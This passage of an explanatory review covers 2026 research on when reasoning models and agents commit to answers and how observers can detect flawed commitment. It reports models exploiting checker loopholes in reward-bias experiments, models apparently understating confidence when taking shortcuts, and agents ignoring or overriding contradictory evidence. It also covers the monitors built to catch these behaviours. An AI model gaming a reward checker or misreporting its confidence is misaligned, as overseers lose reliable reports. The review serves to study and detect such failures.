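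They tested this on four versions of Countdown. Two versions had similar utility, and the one with higher accessibility ended up with less premature confidence. The other two had similar accessibility, and the one with higher utility ended up with less. The results support the account, but the evidence for each factor comes from one comparison.

The scoring of Countdown traces could also make hard problems look worse than they are, because a failed trace has a flat curve and a weighted score near zero. After ordinary training, the average score was −0.018 on a hard version, where the model got 19.1% right, and −0.276 on an easy one, where it got 79.2% right. If the failed traces all scored zero, the successful ones would average about −0.09 and −0.35, so the difference between hard and easy puzzles remains after this rough correction.

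Larger models also committed to an answer earlier. Gai and colleagues found that among Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of premature traces on chemistry questions rose with size, even among correct answers. They interpret this as a sign that larger models are more prone to the problem. A simpler explanation is that larger models know more of the answers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same trend on general-knowledge questions across DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, and they attribute it to the larger models' stored knowledge.

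### Training models to commit later

Gai and colleagues turned the weighted score into a training penalty, which they call progressive confidence shaping. The underlying training method has the model write several attempts at each problem, then reinforces those with above-average reward. Progressive confidence shaping subtracts a constant multiple of each attempt's weighted score from its advantage over the average. A correct attempt that settles on its answer at the start therefore gets less reinforcement than one that reaches it gradually.

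On the hard Countdown puzzles, accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary training to 61.1%. The share of traces with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%, and among correct answers it fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. On the easy puzzles, accuracy barely changed, going from 79.2% to 81.4%. Gains on science questions were 2.9 to 5.8 percentage points across three model sizes. On AIME 2025, a maths competition with 30 problems, the number solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 11 (36.7%) to 13 (43.3%).

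Discouraging early commitment accounts for only part of the Countdown gain. The penalty uses the correct answer, so a failed attempt earns partial credit if it passes through the right answer late in the trace. When Gai and colleagues removed that credit by applying the penalty only to correct attempts, accuracy rose by 24.0 points instead of 42.0. This result is their best evidence that early commitment can cause errors, because they changed the timing of commitment and accuracy changed with it. But it comes from training a small model, and doesn't establish that a finished model's early commitment is likely to be wrong. Rewarding a gradual curve might also teach a model to produce the curve without the reasoning.

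They also tested whether the trained model was more open about misleading hints in maths problems. It acknowledged the hint in only 22.2% of its AIME traces, compared with 15.2% after ordinary training.

### Shortcuts and the entropy score

ConfLens, the framework that Zhang and colleagues built to detect shortcut reasoning, measures confidence after every reasoning step and calculates the area under the resulting curve. They applied it in three settings:

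- **Explicit hint:** the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, and the value is correct.
- **Implicit hint:** the correct answer is hidden in the prompt, for instance as the number of the question, and training teaches the model to use it.
- **Reward bias:** the checker used in training has a loophole. In maths it accepts any answer divisible by 5, and in code any answer containing a "2".

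With hints, a trace counts as a shortcut if the model gets the question right with the hint and wrong without it. With reward bias, it counts if the answer passes the faulty checker but fails a proper one.

Forcing many answers at every step is slow, so Zhang and colleagues devised a faster measure, the Distributional Answer Commitment Score (DACS). They add a marker that opens the answer and record the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Confidence is Σ p log p, the negative of the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. If four options have a probability of 25% each, the score is −1.39. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, the score is −0.17. Calculating the score requires neither the right answer nor repeated sampling.

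DACS can misplace the commitment point because it measures whether the model strongly favours some answer, which may not be the final one. It also uses only the first token, which may be just one digit of a long number.

Zhang and colleagues compared DACS with repeated forced answers and with two kinds of self-report. In one, the model predicts whether its answer will pass or fail. In the other, it gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table shows AUROCs for separating shortcuts from honest reasoning:

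| Task and setting | Repeated answers | DACS | Pass/fail prediction | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, explicit hint | 0.702 | 0.784 | 0.283 | 0.763 |
| Maths, implicit hint | 0.923 | 0.874 | 0.437 | 0.406 |
| Maths, reward bias | 0.941 | 0.904 | 0.467 | 0.475 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.623 | 0.637 | 0.135 | 0.330 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.716 | 0.774 | 0.261 | 0.588 |
| Code, reward bias | 0.743 | 0.773 | 0.572 | 0.540 |

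Both probing methods beat chance in every setting, though only slightly for code with an explicit hint. Eight of the twelve self-report AUROCs are below 0.5, so the models usually reported less confidence when they took a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were deliberately understating their confidence. In the hint settings, however, the lower confidence may accurately reflect difficulty, because shortcuts there are by definition questions that the model fails without help. An AUROC consistently below 0.5 would still be useful, because a reader could reverse the signal, but here the direction changes between settings.

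GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also read the traces and tried to spot the shortcuts. It did worse than ConfLens in every setting, so a plausible written argument is weak evidence that the tested model used that argument to reach its answer.

### Stopping early on purpose

Engineers could use early commitment to reduce computing costs. Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), both much larger than the models in the previous experiments. They made the models answer partway through their reasoning, and also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict the final answer.

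On MMLU, which mostly requires recall, both methods predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning of the trace. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text, could identify the answer only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together as the reasoning continued. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. In one of these, the model discussed all four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changed.

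If DeepSeek-R1 stopped as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it kept 97% of its MMLU accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of its accuracy and used half as many tokens.

These savings are good evidence that the remaining reasoning rarely changes the answer, but weaker evidence that the early answer is right. If a model settles on a wrong answer and would have kept it to the end, stopping early does not lower accuracy.

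Scalena and colleagues looked for the single sentence after which confidence in the final answer jumps. On average, this sentence came nearer the middle of the trace than the end, but its position varied widely by model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. A rule that flags any trace that settles before its midpoint would therefore flag most Gemma traces and far fewer from gpt-oss. The study left out questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, so these early commitments aren't all simple recall.

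They then changed a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when the changes came after the commitment point and 61% when they came before it. Text after that point often includes rechecking and expressions of doubt, which evidently had little effect on the answer.

Stopping early still carries some risk. With a probe trained on one set of maths problems, accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 97% to 86%. Scalena and colleagues advise caution in medicine, law and other fields where even a few traces cut off too soon could do serious harm.

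### Whether early commitment predicts wrong answers

Gai and colleagues' percentages give a rough estimate of how often premature traces ended in wrong answers. On CSQA, o3-mini found flaws in 40.0% of all premature traces but in only 10.0% of the correct ones. Even if it flagged every wrong answer, at least a third of the premature traces must have been wrong. The same calculation gives a minimum of 12% for progressive traces. On GPQA, the minimums are 70% for premature traces and 58% for progressive ones. If o3-mini flagged every wrong answer, these minimums are the actual error rates, and premature traces were wrong more often on both benchmarks. However, the CSQA figures are consistent with a premature group of only about 30 traces, and the comparison doesn't control for question difficulty.

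In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relationship on the same common-sense benchmark. They averaged the probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to its final answer after each reasoning step, so settling on an answer early and keeping it produced a high score. Higher scores predicted correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.76 on CSQA and 0.75 to 0.84 across four benchmarks. Measures based only on the word probabilities of the final output had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.59.

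The two findings may be compatible, because the studies summarise the curves differently. A trace that starts at 90% and rises slowly to 100% is progressive by Gai and colleagues' measure and highly committed by Yu and colleagues'. If many correct answers to easy questions have curves like that, they would count in favour of gradual reasoning in one study and early commitment in the other.

Results on harder questions don't clearly support the warning either. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B give answers partway through its reasoning on AIME competition problems. Correct traces often reached high confidence early, while confidence in wrong ones fluctuated. Confidence eventually rose in the wrong traces too, so the early part of the confidence curve separated correct traces from wrong ones better than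 the late part. Their stopping rule ends a trace when confidence is high enough or enough signs of instability have accumulated, and it uses 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full-length reasoning.

Other studies disagree about which part of the trace is most useful as evidence. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports "committed failures" in five model families, in which uncertainty in an early part of the trace predicts failure better than the whole trace does. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found the strongest signal near the end. On visual maths problems, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence in its final answer grew at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

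Much of the early signal may come from the difficulty of the question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) trained a predictor on models' internal states to tell which traces would end in a correct answer. It worked on new questions but did much worse at separating right from wrong traces of the same question. The second test is closer to what a recipient needs, because the recipient already has an estimate of the question's difficulty and wants to know whether this particular trace is right.

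A model sometimes settles on a wrong answer and never recovers, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did on some of the image questions described earlier. Averaged over its errors on those questions, the correct option was slightly ahead before any reasoning, at 0.285 to 0.268, but the wrong option was ahead by the time the reasoning was a quarter done, and it stayed ahead. *The Image Still Has a Say* also found that the image still supported the correct option more strongly, so the information needed to correct the answer was available. Even so, an alarm that flagged answers settled by the midpoint would have caught only 33.8% of the errors.

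*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied a more extreme case. A user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the model has to say whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because walking leaves the car at home. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, driving in 10 and neither in 6. Depending on the instructions, it committed to the wrong answer in 85% to 100% of the sampled runs, and telling it that the car was parked in the user's driveway didn't help.

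Longer thinking made almost no difference to the rate of wrong commitments. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the rate fell to between 45% and 95% when the model reasoned before answering, but 31 of the 35 reasoning runs with no recommendation had run out of tokens mid-thought. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the rate went back up to between 85% and 100%. Anyone who measures commitment in traces with a length limit can mistake cut-off reasoning for a lack of commitment.

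Jo also used a second model to interpret Qwen3-8B's internal activations just before it gave its recommendation. The interpretation was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including 5 of the 6 that ended in the correct answer. So "walk", the wrong answer, seems to have been the model's default, which longer reasoning occasionally overrode. But this is one question and one model, and the model fails so consistently that the timing of its commitment can't help separate good runs from bad ones. Similarly, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found several confident wrong answers that the model repeated word for word when it had some room to reason, but didn't report how often this happened across repeated runs.

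Zhang and colleagues' reward-bias setting provides the clearest link between early commitment and wrong answers, because a shortcut there fails the proper checker. DACS separated those wrong answers from honest correct ones with an AUROC of 0.904 in maths. However, training had taught the model to aim for multiples of 5, which made this kind of early commitment unusually easy to detect.

The evidence that early commitment is a sign of flawed reasoning is therefore reasonably good for shortcuts and mixed for ordinary questions. Early commitment alone does not reliably indicate a wrong answer, and on easy questions it may be a sign of a correct one. None of these studies compares the error rates of traces that settle early and late on equally hard tasks, and the warning depends on that comparison.

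### What a recipient would need

Checkpoint probing requires the full reasoning trace, not just a summary, and the ability to restart the model from the middle of it. DACS also requires the model's token probabilities, and Boppana and colleagues' probe requires its internal activations. Someone who runs an open model can get all of these, but someone who receives a finished document from a commercial agent usually can't.

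That person can still approximate the first point on the curve by giving the same question to the same model several times with reasoning turned off. If the quick answers match the agent's answer on a task that should have needed work, the reasoning may not have contributed much. That is a good reason to check the answer without relying on the agent's explanation, although the answer may still be right.

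The method also works best when the answer is short, such as a letter or number, because a program can easily compare two of them. Software patches are harder to compare because two patches can look different and do the same thing. Gai and colleagues switched to the correct answer in Countdown partly because deciding whether two equations are equivalent takes extra work. For an open-ended report, there may be no single answer to force. Even for a short answer, taking ten samples at each of eleven checkpoints requires 110 additional answers.

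Most of the evidence, including all the main results on flawed reasoning and shortcuts, comes from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The strongest agents of late 2026 may settle on their answers at different points, especially since Scalena and colleagues found large differences between model families. Their study left out tasks with tools, where an agent may have no single final answer and can receive new evidence after committing to a plan.

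## Checking whether a tool-using agent stays open to evidence

Unlike a model that answers without tools, a tool-using agent gathers information as it works, and its early choices affect what it finds. If it begins with the wrong search or the wrong hypothesis, it may never find the evidence that would have corrected it.

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) found this problem in agents that answer questions about large codebases. One agent tended to fail with a fluent, confident answer. In 53.6% of its failures, it didn't find or read the right code, despite spending an average of 12.6 tool calls on the search, so a long search doesn't show that an agent looked in the right place.

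In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and deliberately started a GPT-4o research agent from either the most or the least plausible one. Later evidence overturned 24.0% of the conclusions the agent had accepted along the way when it started from the most plausible belief, and 46.4% when it started from the least plausible. The worse start also lowered the share of reference findings in the agent's reports from 17.5% to 12.9% on one benchmark.

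The researchers also built a control layer that blocks hard-to-undo conclusions and retracts accepted ones when new evidence contradicts them. In the standard setup, the share of conclusions that were overturned fell from 31.7% to 13.1%, but the share of reference findings that the reports included rose only from 16.2% to 19.6%. Premature commitment was probably one cause of the gaps, but not the main one.

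### Comparing internal states across runs

Mehta and Datta looked inside the model for signs of settling. They compared their ten runs of each question at the same step, whereas checkpoint probing interrupts a single trace. The Llama agent could search for documents, retrieve one or give a final answer. Half of the 100 questions were easy yes-or-no comparisons, and the other half were hard and required at least two retrievals.

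At the end of step 4, they recorded the model's internal state, a list of 8,192 numbers, and calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of runs, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. They compared each question's average similarity with how much its runs varied in length, measured as the standard deviation of the step count divided by its mean.

Across the 94 questions with enough data, the correlation was −0.35, so runs with similar internal states at step 4 tended to have similar lengths. This modest link accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions. It appeared only on the easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on the hard ones. The measure was therefore useless on the questions where a recipient most needs a warning. Mehta and Datta found the overall link again in two other models and on a second set of questions.

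Much of the link arises because runs that read the same text end up in similar states. The similarity of the text retrieved in the first three steps predicted stable behaviour better than internal states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for this similarity, internal states did not significantly improve the prediction. A recipient who has several logs but no access to the model's internals can therefore compare the retrieved text instead.

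Similar internal states don't indicate a correct answer either. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent usually got right with 21 that it usually got wrong, mostly with the same answer. Average similarity was 0.903 for the right answers and 0.932 for the repeated wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, the 21 may include some correct answers, because the scoring appears to have used strict text matching, which put the agent's accuracy at 70%. In a later experiment with looser matching, the standard agent scored 92.3% and was consistently wrong on only 4 of 100 questions. The earlier count of 23 questions that the agent got wrong in all ten runs is probably too high for the same reason.

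The AUROC of 0.81 for predicting variable behaviour from three partial runs also needs caution, because the test seems to have compared only the fifth of questions with the most variable behaviour and the fifth with the least. When the test included every question, the same method scored 0.73, even with all ten runs.

Mehta and Datta also used a prompt at step 3 to tell the agent to commit to a reasoning strategy and not to change it or start over. Run lengths then varied 28% less than after a neutral prompt of the same length. They varied 15% less than in runs with no added prompt, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy was 90.8% with the commitment prompt and 92.3% without it, and the agent still failed the four questions it had consistently answered incorrectly.

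### What agreement between runs can establish

Agreement between runs does provide some evidence that an agent is right. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where their ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, but only 41% to 65% of the time where the runs used four or more.

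Much of this gap reflects how hard the questions were. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between consistency and correctness was 0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and about zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mehta attributes the Claude result to the model being consistently right on most questions, which left little variation to explain.

On hard questions, models often repeated the same wrong answer. In 61 cases a model behaved consistently on a hard question, and the scoring marked 52 of the answers wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct but worded differently, which leaves roughly 36 real errors, or 60% of the consistent cases. Some of these errors were inevitable, since Mehta defined hard questions as those that models usually failed.

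Requiring three runs to agree raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the models but barely helped Gemini. About one in eight of those three models' unanimous answers was still wrong. Consistent errors made up 61% of all errors by Claude, the most consistent model, and 25% of those by Llama, the least consistent. Agreement between runs may therefore catch a smaller share of agents' mistakes as they become more consistent.

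Coding agents can repeat a mistake across runs. For *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but only 44% of its patches passed the tests. All five runs failed on 19 tasks with GPT-5, 33 with Llama 4 Maverick, 7 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one task, an astronomy library silently converted a certain kind of array when a user added it to a table. The fix was to delete the conversion. Claude misinterpreted the task in all five of its runs, keeping the conversion and adding a warning, and took 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about 7 steps. Someone who ran both models five times each would have gotten the same wrong fix all ten times.

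Mehta found that the repeated wrong patches were much more alike than patches for different tasks. That is weak evidence that similarity is a warning sign, because correct patches for the same bug would also resemble each other. Asking the agent to explain the bug before editing hardly changed the success rate, which went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5.

In another test, Mehta checked more directly whether agents respond to evidence by fixing the bug before the agent started but leaving the bug report unchanged. All four models still edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of runs, although running it could have shown them there was nothing to fix. *GraphACM* (2026), which proposes another measure of consistency between runs, warns against using consistency alone to authorise consequential actions.

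### How scientific agents use evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do with the evidence they collect. It covers more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, including identifying metal ions in a solution, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra and running molecular simulations. The researchers paired GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B with two simple agent setups.

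The analysis of reasoning uses a much smaller sample of about 620 traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments, then added links between them, such as "tests" and "contradicts". The researchers searched the resulting graphs for patterns such as ignored evidence, which they defined as evidence that no later step used.

Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and made claims they never tested in 53%. They revised a belief in response to contradictory evidence in 26% and used several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%.

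Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that 68% is the share of tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, so a long run with one unused result counts the same as a run that ignored everything. That may be why Claude, the best performer of the three, also had the highest rate, at 81%, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude tended to make more tool calls, so it had more results to leave unused.

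The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent met no contradictory evidence, so it doesn't mean that agents dismissed such evidence in the other 74%. Agents left contradictions unresolved in 8% to 24% of traces, depending on the model.

The labels are probably reasonable but not precise. Experts agreed with 95.7% of them in a sample of 25 traces, but they seem to have been checking Claude's labels, which is easier than labelling a trace from scratch. The appendix also gives conflicting rates for individual models.

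In one trace, Claude left a contradiction unresolved. It had proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester, but when it simulated the ester's spectrum, it found a signal for six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. Claude wrote that the compound was therefore not an isopropyl ester, but later submitted isopropyl ester as its answer anyway, reasoning that simulations can have errors.

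Ríos-García and colleagues also replayed most of a failed run and let the agent continue from there. In structure identification and ion identification, the success rate dropped to 12% or less. They conclude that faulty reasoning strongly anchors the agent. In ion identification, the failed run may also have used up some of the limited sample, which could explain part of the drop.

### Checks on the log

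These findings suggest that a recipient with access to the log could check when the first hypothesis appears, whether any later step could have refuted it, and how the agent responded if one did. The evidence that these checks predict errors is uneven. Ríos-García and colleagues report how common their patterns are, but not whether runs with those patterns end in more wrong answers.

None of these studies examines whether the timing of the first hypothesis predicts error. An early hypothesis may be harmless if the agent later tests it. Ríos-García and colleagues call a commitment premature only if the agent never tested the hypothesis, and they found such commitments in 5% to 11% of traces, depending on the model.

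It is also hard to tell from a log when a run went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from different steps of failed runs and measured how often they then succeeded. They defined the decisive step as the one with the largest fall in the success rate. Four OpenAI models then read the logs of 47 failed runs and tried to find the first mistake, but only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

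A human annotator flagged at most one of the successful runs. But in failed runs, the chance of success did not fall at half of the marked steps that the researchers tested. In some runs the chance fell gradually, so there may have been no single turning point.

There is better evidence for checking whether a later step could have refuted the hypothesis. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, invented networks of 20 genes with one hidden fault. The agents could raise, lower or block genes and observe the effects before naming the fault. Agents that pushed the true cause both up and down were right 71% of the time. Those that tested it in only one direction were right 4% of the time, and those that never tested it were always wrong.

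A recipient can't apply this result directly, because doing so requires knowing the true cause. The agents may also have tested the true cause more thoroughly because they already suspected it. A recipient can check whether the agent tested the cause it eventually named in ways that could have counted against it. That check seems sensible, but the 71% figure doesn't apply to it. Counting experiments doesn't help, since sessions with more experiments than was typical for the model had 26% accuracy, compared with 29% for those with fewer.

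Even a well-chosen experiment is not enough if the agent misreads the result. On problems where experiments could distinguish between the competing faults, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but only 30% of those sessions ended in the right diagnosis. One agent tested the gene G008 in three ways, and each result fitted the true fault better than it fitted G008 as the cause. Fourteen experiments later, the agent still named G008. Its proposed remedy worked anyway, so a successful fix doesn't show that the agent's explanation was right.

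The models mostly struggled to work out what each explanation predicted. When Gogleva and colleagues supplied the predictions for two competing faults, the models chose correctly in 88% to 100% of logs, compared with 51% to 74% without them. To judge whether the agent should have changed its conclusion, a recipient therefore needs to compare those predictions with the results, possibly with help from someone who knows the subject.

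The remaining check is to look at what the agent did when evidence went against its hypothesis. No one has tested whether this check predicts errors when used the way a recipient would use it. A test would compare the error rates of runs that revised their hypothesis with those of runs that did not. The log may also be incomplete. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that a planning agent never explicitly recorded a belief and updated it, whereas a protocol that required such records produced revisions tied to specific evidence.

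An agent can ignore evidence and still answer correctly. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, then edited the data to remove or reverse the evidence for the correct answer. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 followed the reversed evidence in only 61% of runs. But they were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% with no data, so their prior knowledge was usually correct. Sonnet 5, which got every original question right, followed reversed evidence least often, and Haiku 4.5, which was the least accurate, followed it most often.

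Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, and the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, but when they saw the real names they often relied on what they already knew. This is most dangerous when a recipient's data differ from what is generally true, as they may for an unusual patient or a company with its own rules.

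Zhang and Li also prove that a single log can't show whether an answer depended on the evidence, because two agents can produce identical logs and still respond differently to changed data. A recipient can test this by reversing an important piece of the input, running the agent again and seeing whether the answer changes. It may also help to ask the agent whether the data support its answer. When the evidence was reversed, agents claimed full support in 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the evidence.

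## Reading length, hesitation and changes of plan

A recipient who can't restart a model partway through its reasoning may still be able to see how much it wrote or how many steps it took. Language models usually produce longer traces before wrong answers than before correct ones, so a quick answer isn't necessarily careless or a long one thorough.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, measured the length of reasoning traces from three open models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. On four benchmarks covering academic subjects, olympiad maths and trivia, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one. But the two groups overlapped heavily, and length alone distinguished wrong traces from right ones with an average AUROC of only 0.686.

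### Trace length as a signal

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) proposed using trace length to measure confidence, which requires only one run and no special prompt. They tested four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5 on ten sets of questions. The average AUROC for length was within 0.03 of that for stated confidence, and adding the two scores beat either alone in 110 of 120 comparisons. Length was a much weaker signal in the original Qwen2.5, so they concluded that reasoning training had created it.

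They also checked whether length only reflects difficulty. On 10,000 maths questions that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty, length still beat chance among questions of similar difficulty, though it tended to work less well on the hardest. This is close to the comparison a recipient needs, but it relies on a language model's difficulty labels.

Another possible explanation was that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, which pushes models towards longer wrong answers. Devic and colleagues trained a small model with and without this division. The AUROC for length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after training with the division and 0.591 after training without it. The division therefore doesn't seem to be the cause, but the training effect was small in both cases.

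Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that length is informative only for models trained to reason. The study collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from eight models, counting Qwen3 with reasoning on and off as separate models. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the average AUROC for length was 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning training, had the highest AUROC, 0.929. On AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, length reached 0.965.

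Althoubi attributes the disagreement to question format. Length had AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, which resemble much of what Devic and colleagues used. Open-ended problems produce a wider range of lengths, and multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses that no signal can detect.

The effect of guessing can be large. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, and a blind guess is right with probability *c*, then a model with accuracy *a* knows the answer to a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the questions. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% right on four-option science questions, so K = (0.386 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.18. More than half of its right answers were therefore lucky guesses, and Althoubi calculates that no signal from the model's own output could have exceeded an AUROC of 0.735.

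The high figures on maths probably also reflect how much the problems vary in difficulty, so a recipient who can already estimate difficulty well would learn less from length.

Length is also a weaker signal on other kinds of task. Its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on Althoubi's other four benchmarks than on MATH-500, and it dropped for all eight models. Two of those benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the format probably explains some of the drop.

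Models differ too. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, sorted each model's 450 attempts at MATH-500 problems by length and divided them into tenths. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Model | Shortest tenth | All but the longest tenth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 84% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84% | 76% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 84% | 78% | 73% |
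| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93% | 81% | 84% |

Checking only the longest tenth of DeepSeek-R1's traces would find 25 of its 91 errors, or 27%. Doing the same for Qwen3 would find 7 of its 85 errors, or 8%, which is slightly worse than checking a tenth at random. The shortest three tenths of Qwen3's traces were 94% right and the rest 76%, so Zhai and colleagues go a little too far in saying that the model shows essentially no link between length and accuracy.

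The shortest traces did fairly well in all four models, so a short trace was not a sign of carelessness here. The researchers capped each trace at 8,192 tokens, which may explain some of the long failures, because a model that reaches the cap can't finish its answer.

### Hesitation and changes of plan

Long traces tend to contain more words such as "wait" and "maybe", so a count of these words can seem informative only because it tracks length. Devic and colleagues found that counting a single word, usually "maybe", worked almost as well as length for one model, with an average AUROC of 0.724 compared with 0.728 for length. They picked the best word for each dataset after seeing the results, which inflates the word count's score.

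Althoubi counted hedging expressions in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 problems and got an AUROC of 0.807. After a statistical correction for length, it fell to 0.474, no better than guessing. Braun and colleagues counted how many different words of uncertainty each trace contained and got AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.63, or 0.52 to 0.59 among traces of similar length. When they subtracted the number of different words expressing certainty, the AUROCs fell to 0.33 to 0.42, which means that wrong traces tended to have more certainty words relative to uncertainty words than correct traces did.

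Changes of plan look like a more promising warning sign, but the evidence may reflect only one verbal habit in one family of models. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that signs of an abandoned strategy, such as "let me try another way", are 4.1 to 4.3 times more common in incorrect traces. Its appendix gives the same ratio for the word "alternatively" alone, in traces from Nvidia's Nemotron models. The ratio also compares counts per trace, and incorrect traces are longer, which may account for some of the difference.

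Lee and colleagues measured rates of hedging and abandoned strategies per 100 words in 960 traces from a small Nemotron model on AIME 2024. The hedging rate was about 0.5 in both right and wrong traces, and abandoned strategies were rare in both.

Repeated calculation was a better signal. In the shortest fifth of traces, wrong traces repeated earlier calculations 14.6 times per 100 words, compared with 4.9 times in right ones. The gap was smaller in longer traces and disappeared in the longest fifth. The comparison pools 30 problems, so the gap may simply reflect harder problems requiring more recalculation.

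Good work can also include expressions of doubt. Lee and colleagues trained the model to avoid reasoning that leads away from a correct answer. Compared with a standard training method, abandoned strategies fell from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace, while remarks such as "that can't be right" rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 58.1% to 59.5%. The model may have been correcting errors instead of starting over.

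*SELFDOUBT* (2026) proposes a measure based on this distinction, the hedge-to-verify ratio, which compares how much doubt a trace expresses with how much explicit checking it contains. A recipient can similarly look at whether the model followed each expression of doubt with a check.

### How people and models spend time on errors

The intuition that quick work is bad may come from experience with people. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with six open reasoning models on several tasks. The main task was H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

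Wang measured duration in seconds for people and in reasoning tokens for models, then took logarithms. The main descriptive measure is Cohen's d, which is the average log duration of wrong attempts minus that of right attempts, divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means wrong attempts took longer. For example, if wrong attempts typically take twice as long, the difference in natural logarithms is 0.69, and with a standard deviation of 0.5, d is about 1.4. Wang compares each group's wrong attempts only with its own right ones, so seconds never have to be converted into tokens.

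On H-ARC, d was between 1.47 and 3.13 for the four models with enough data and −0.10 for people. But these figures mix the effect of errors with the effect of difficulty. QwQ-32B, for instance, failed 380 of its 400 puzzles, so its 20 successes were probably on easy ones.

Wang therefore also compared attempts at the same puzzle. Successful human attempts were about 27% longer than failed ones, while successful model traces were about 21% shorter. People seem to fail more often by giving up early, and models by continuing without making progress.

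This is only an average, and some people worked hard but still failed. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Results on a test of physical and social intuition showed the same pattern, though the human difference was not statistically significant. When Wang analysed people and models separately on a test of relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both. Each model made only 5 to 8 errors on that test, so this exception is uncertain.

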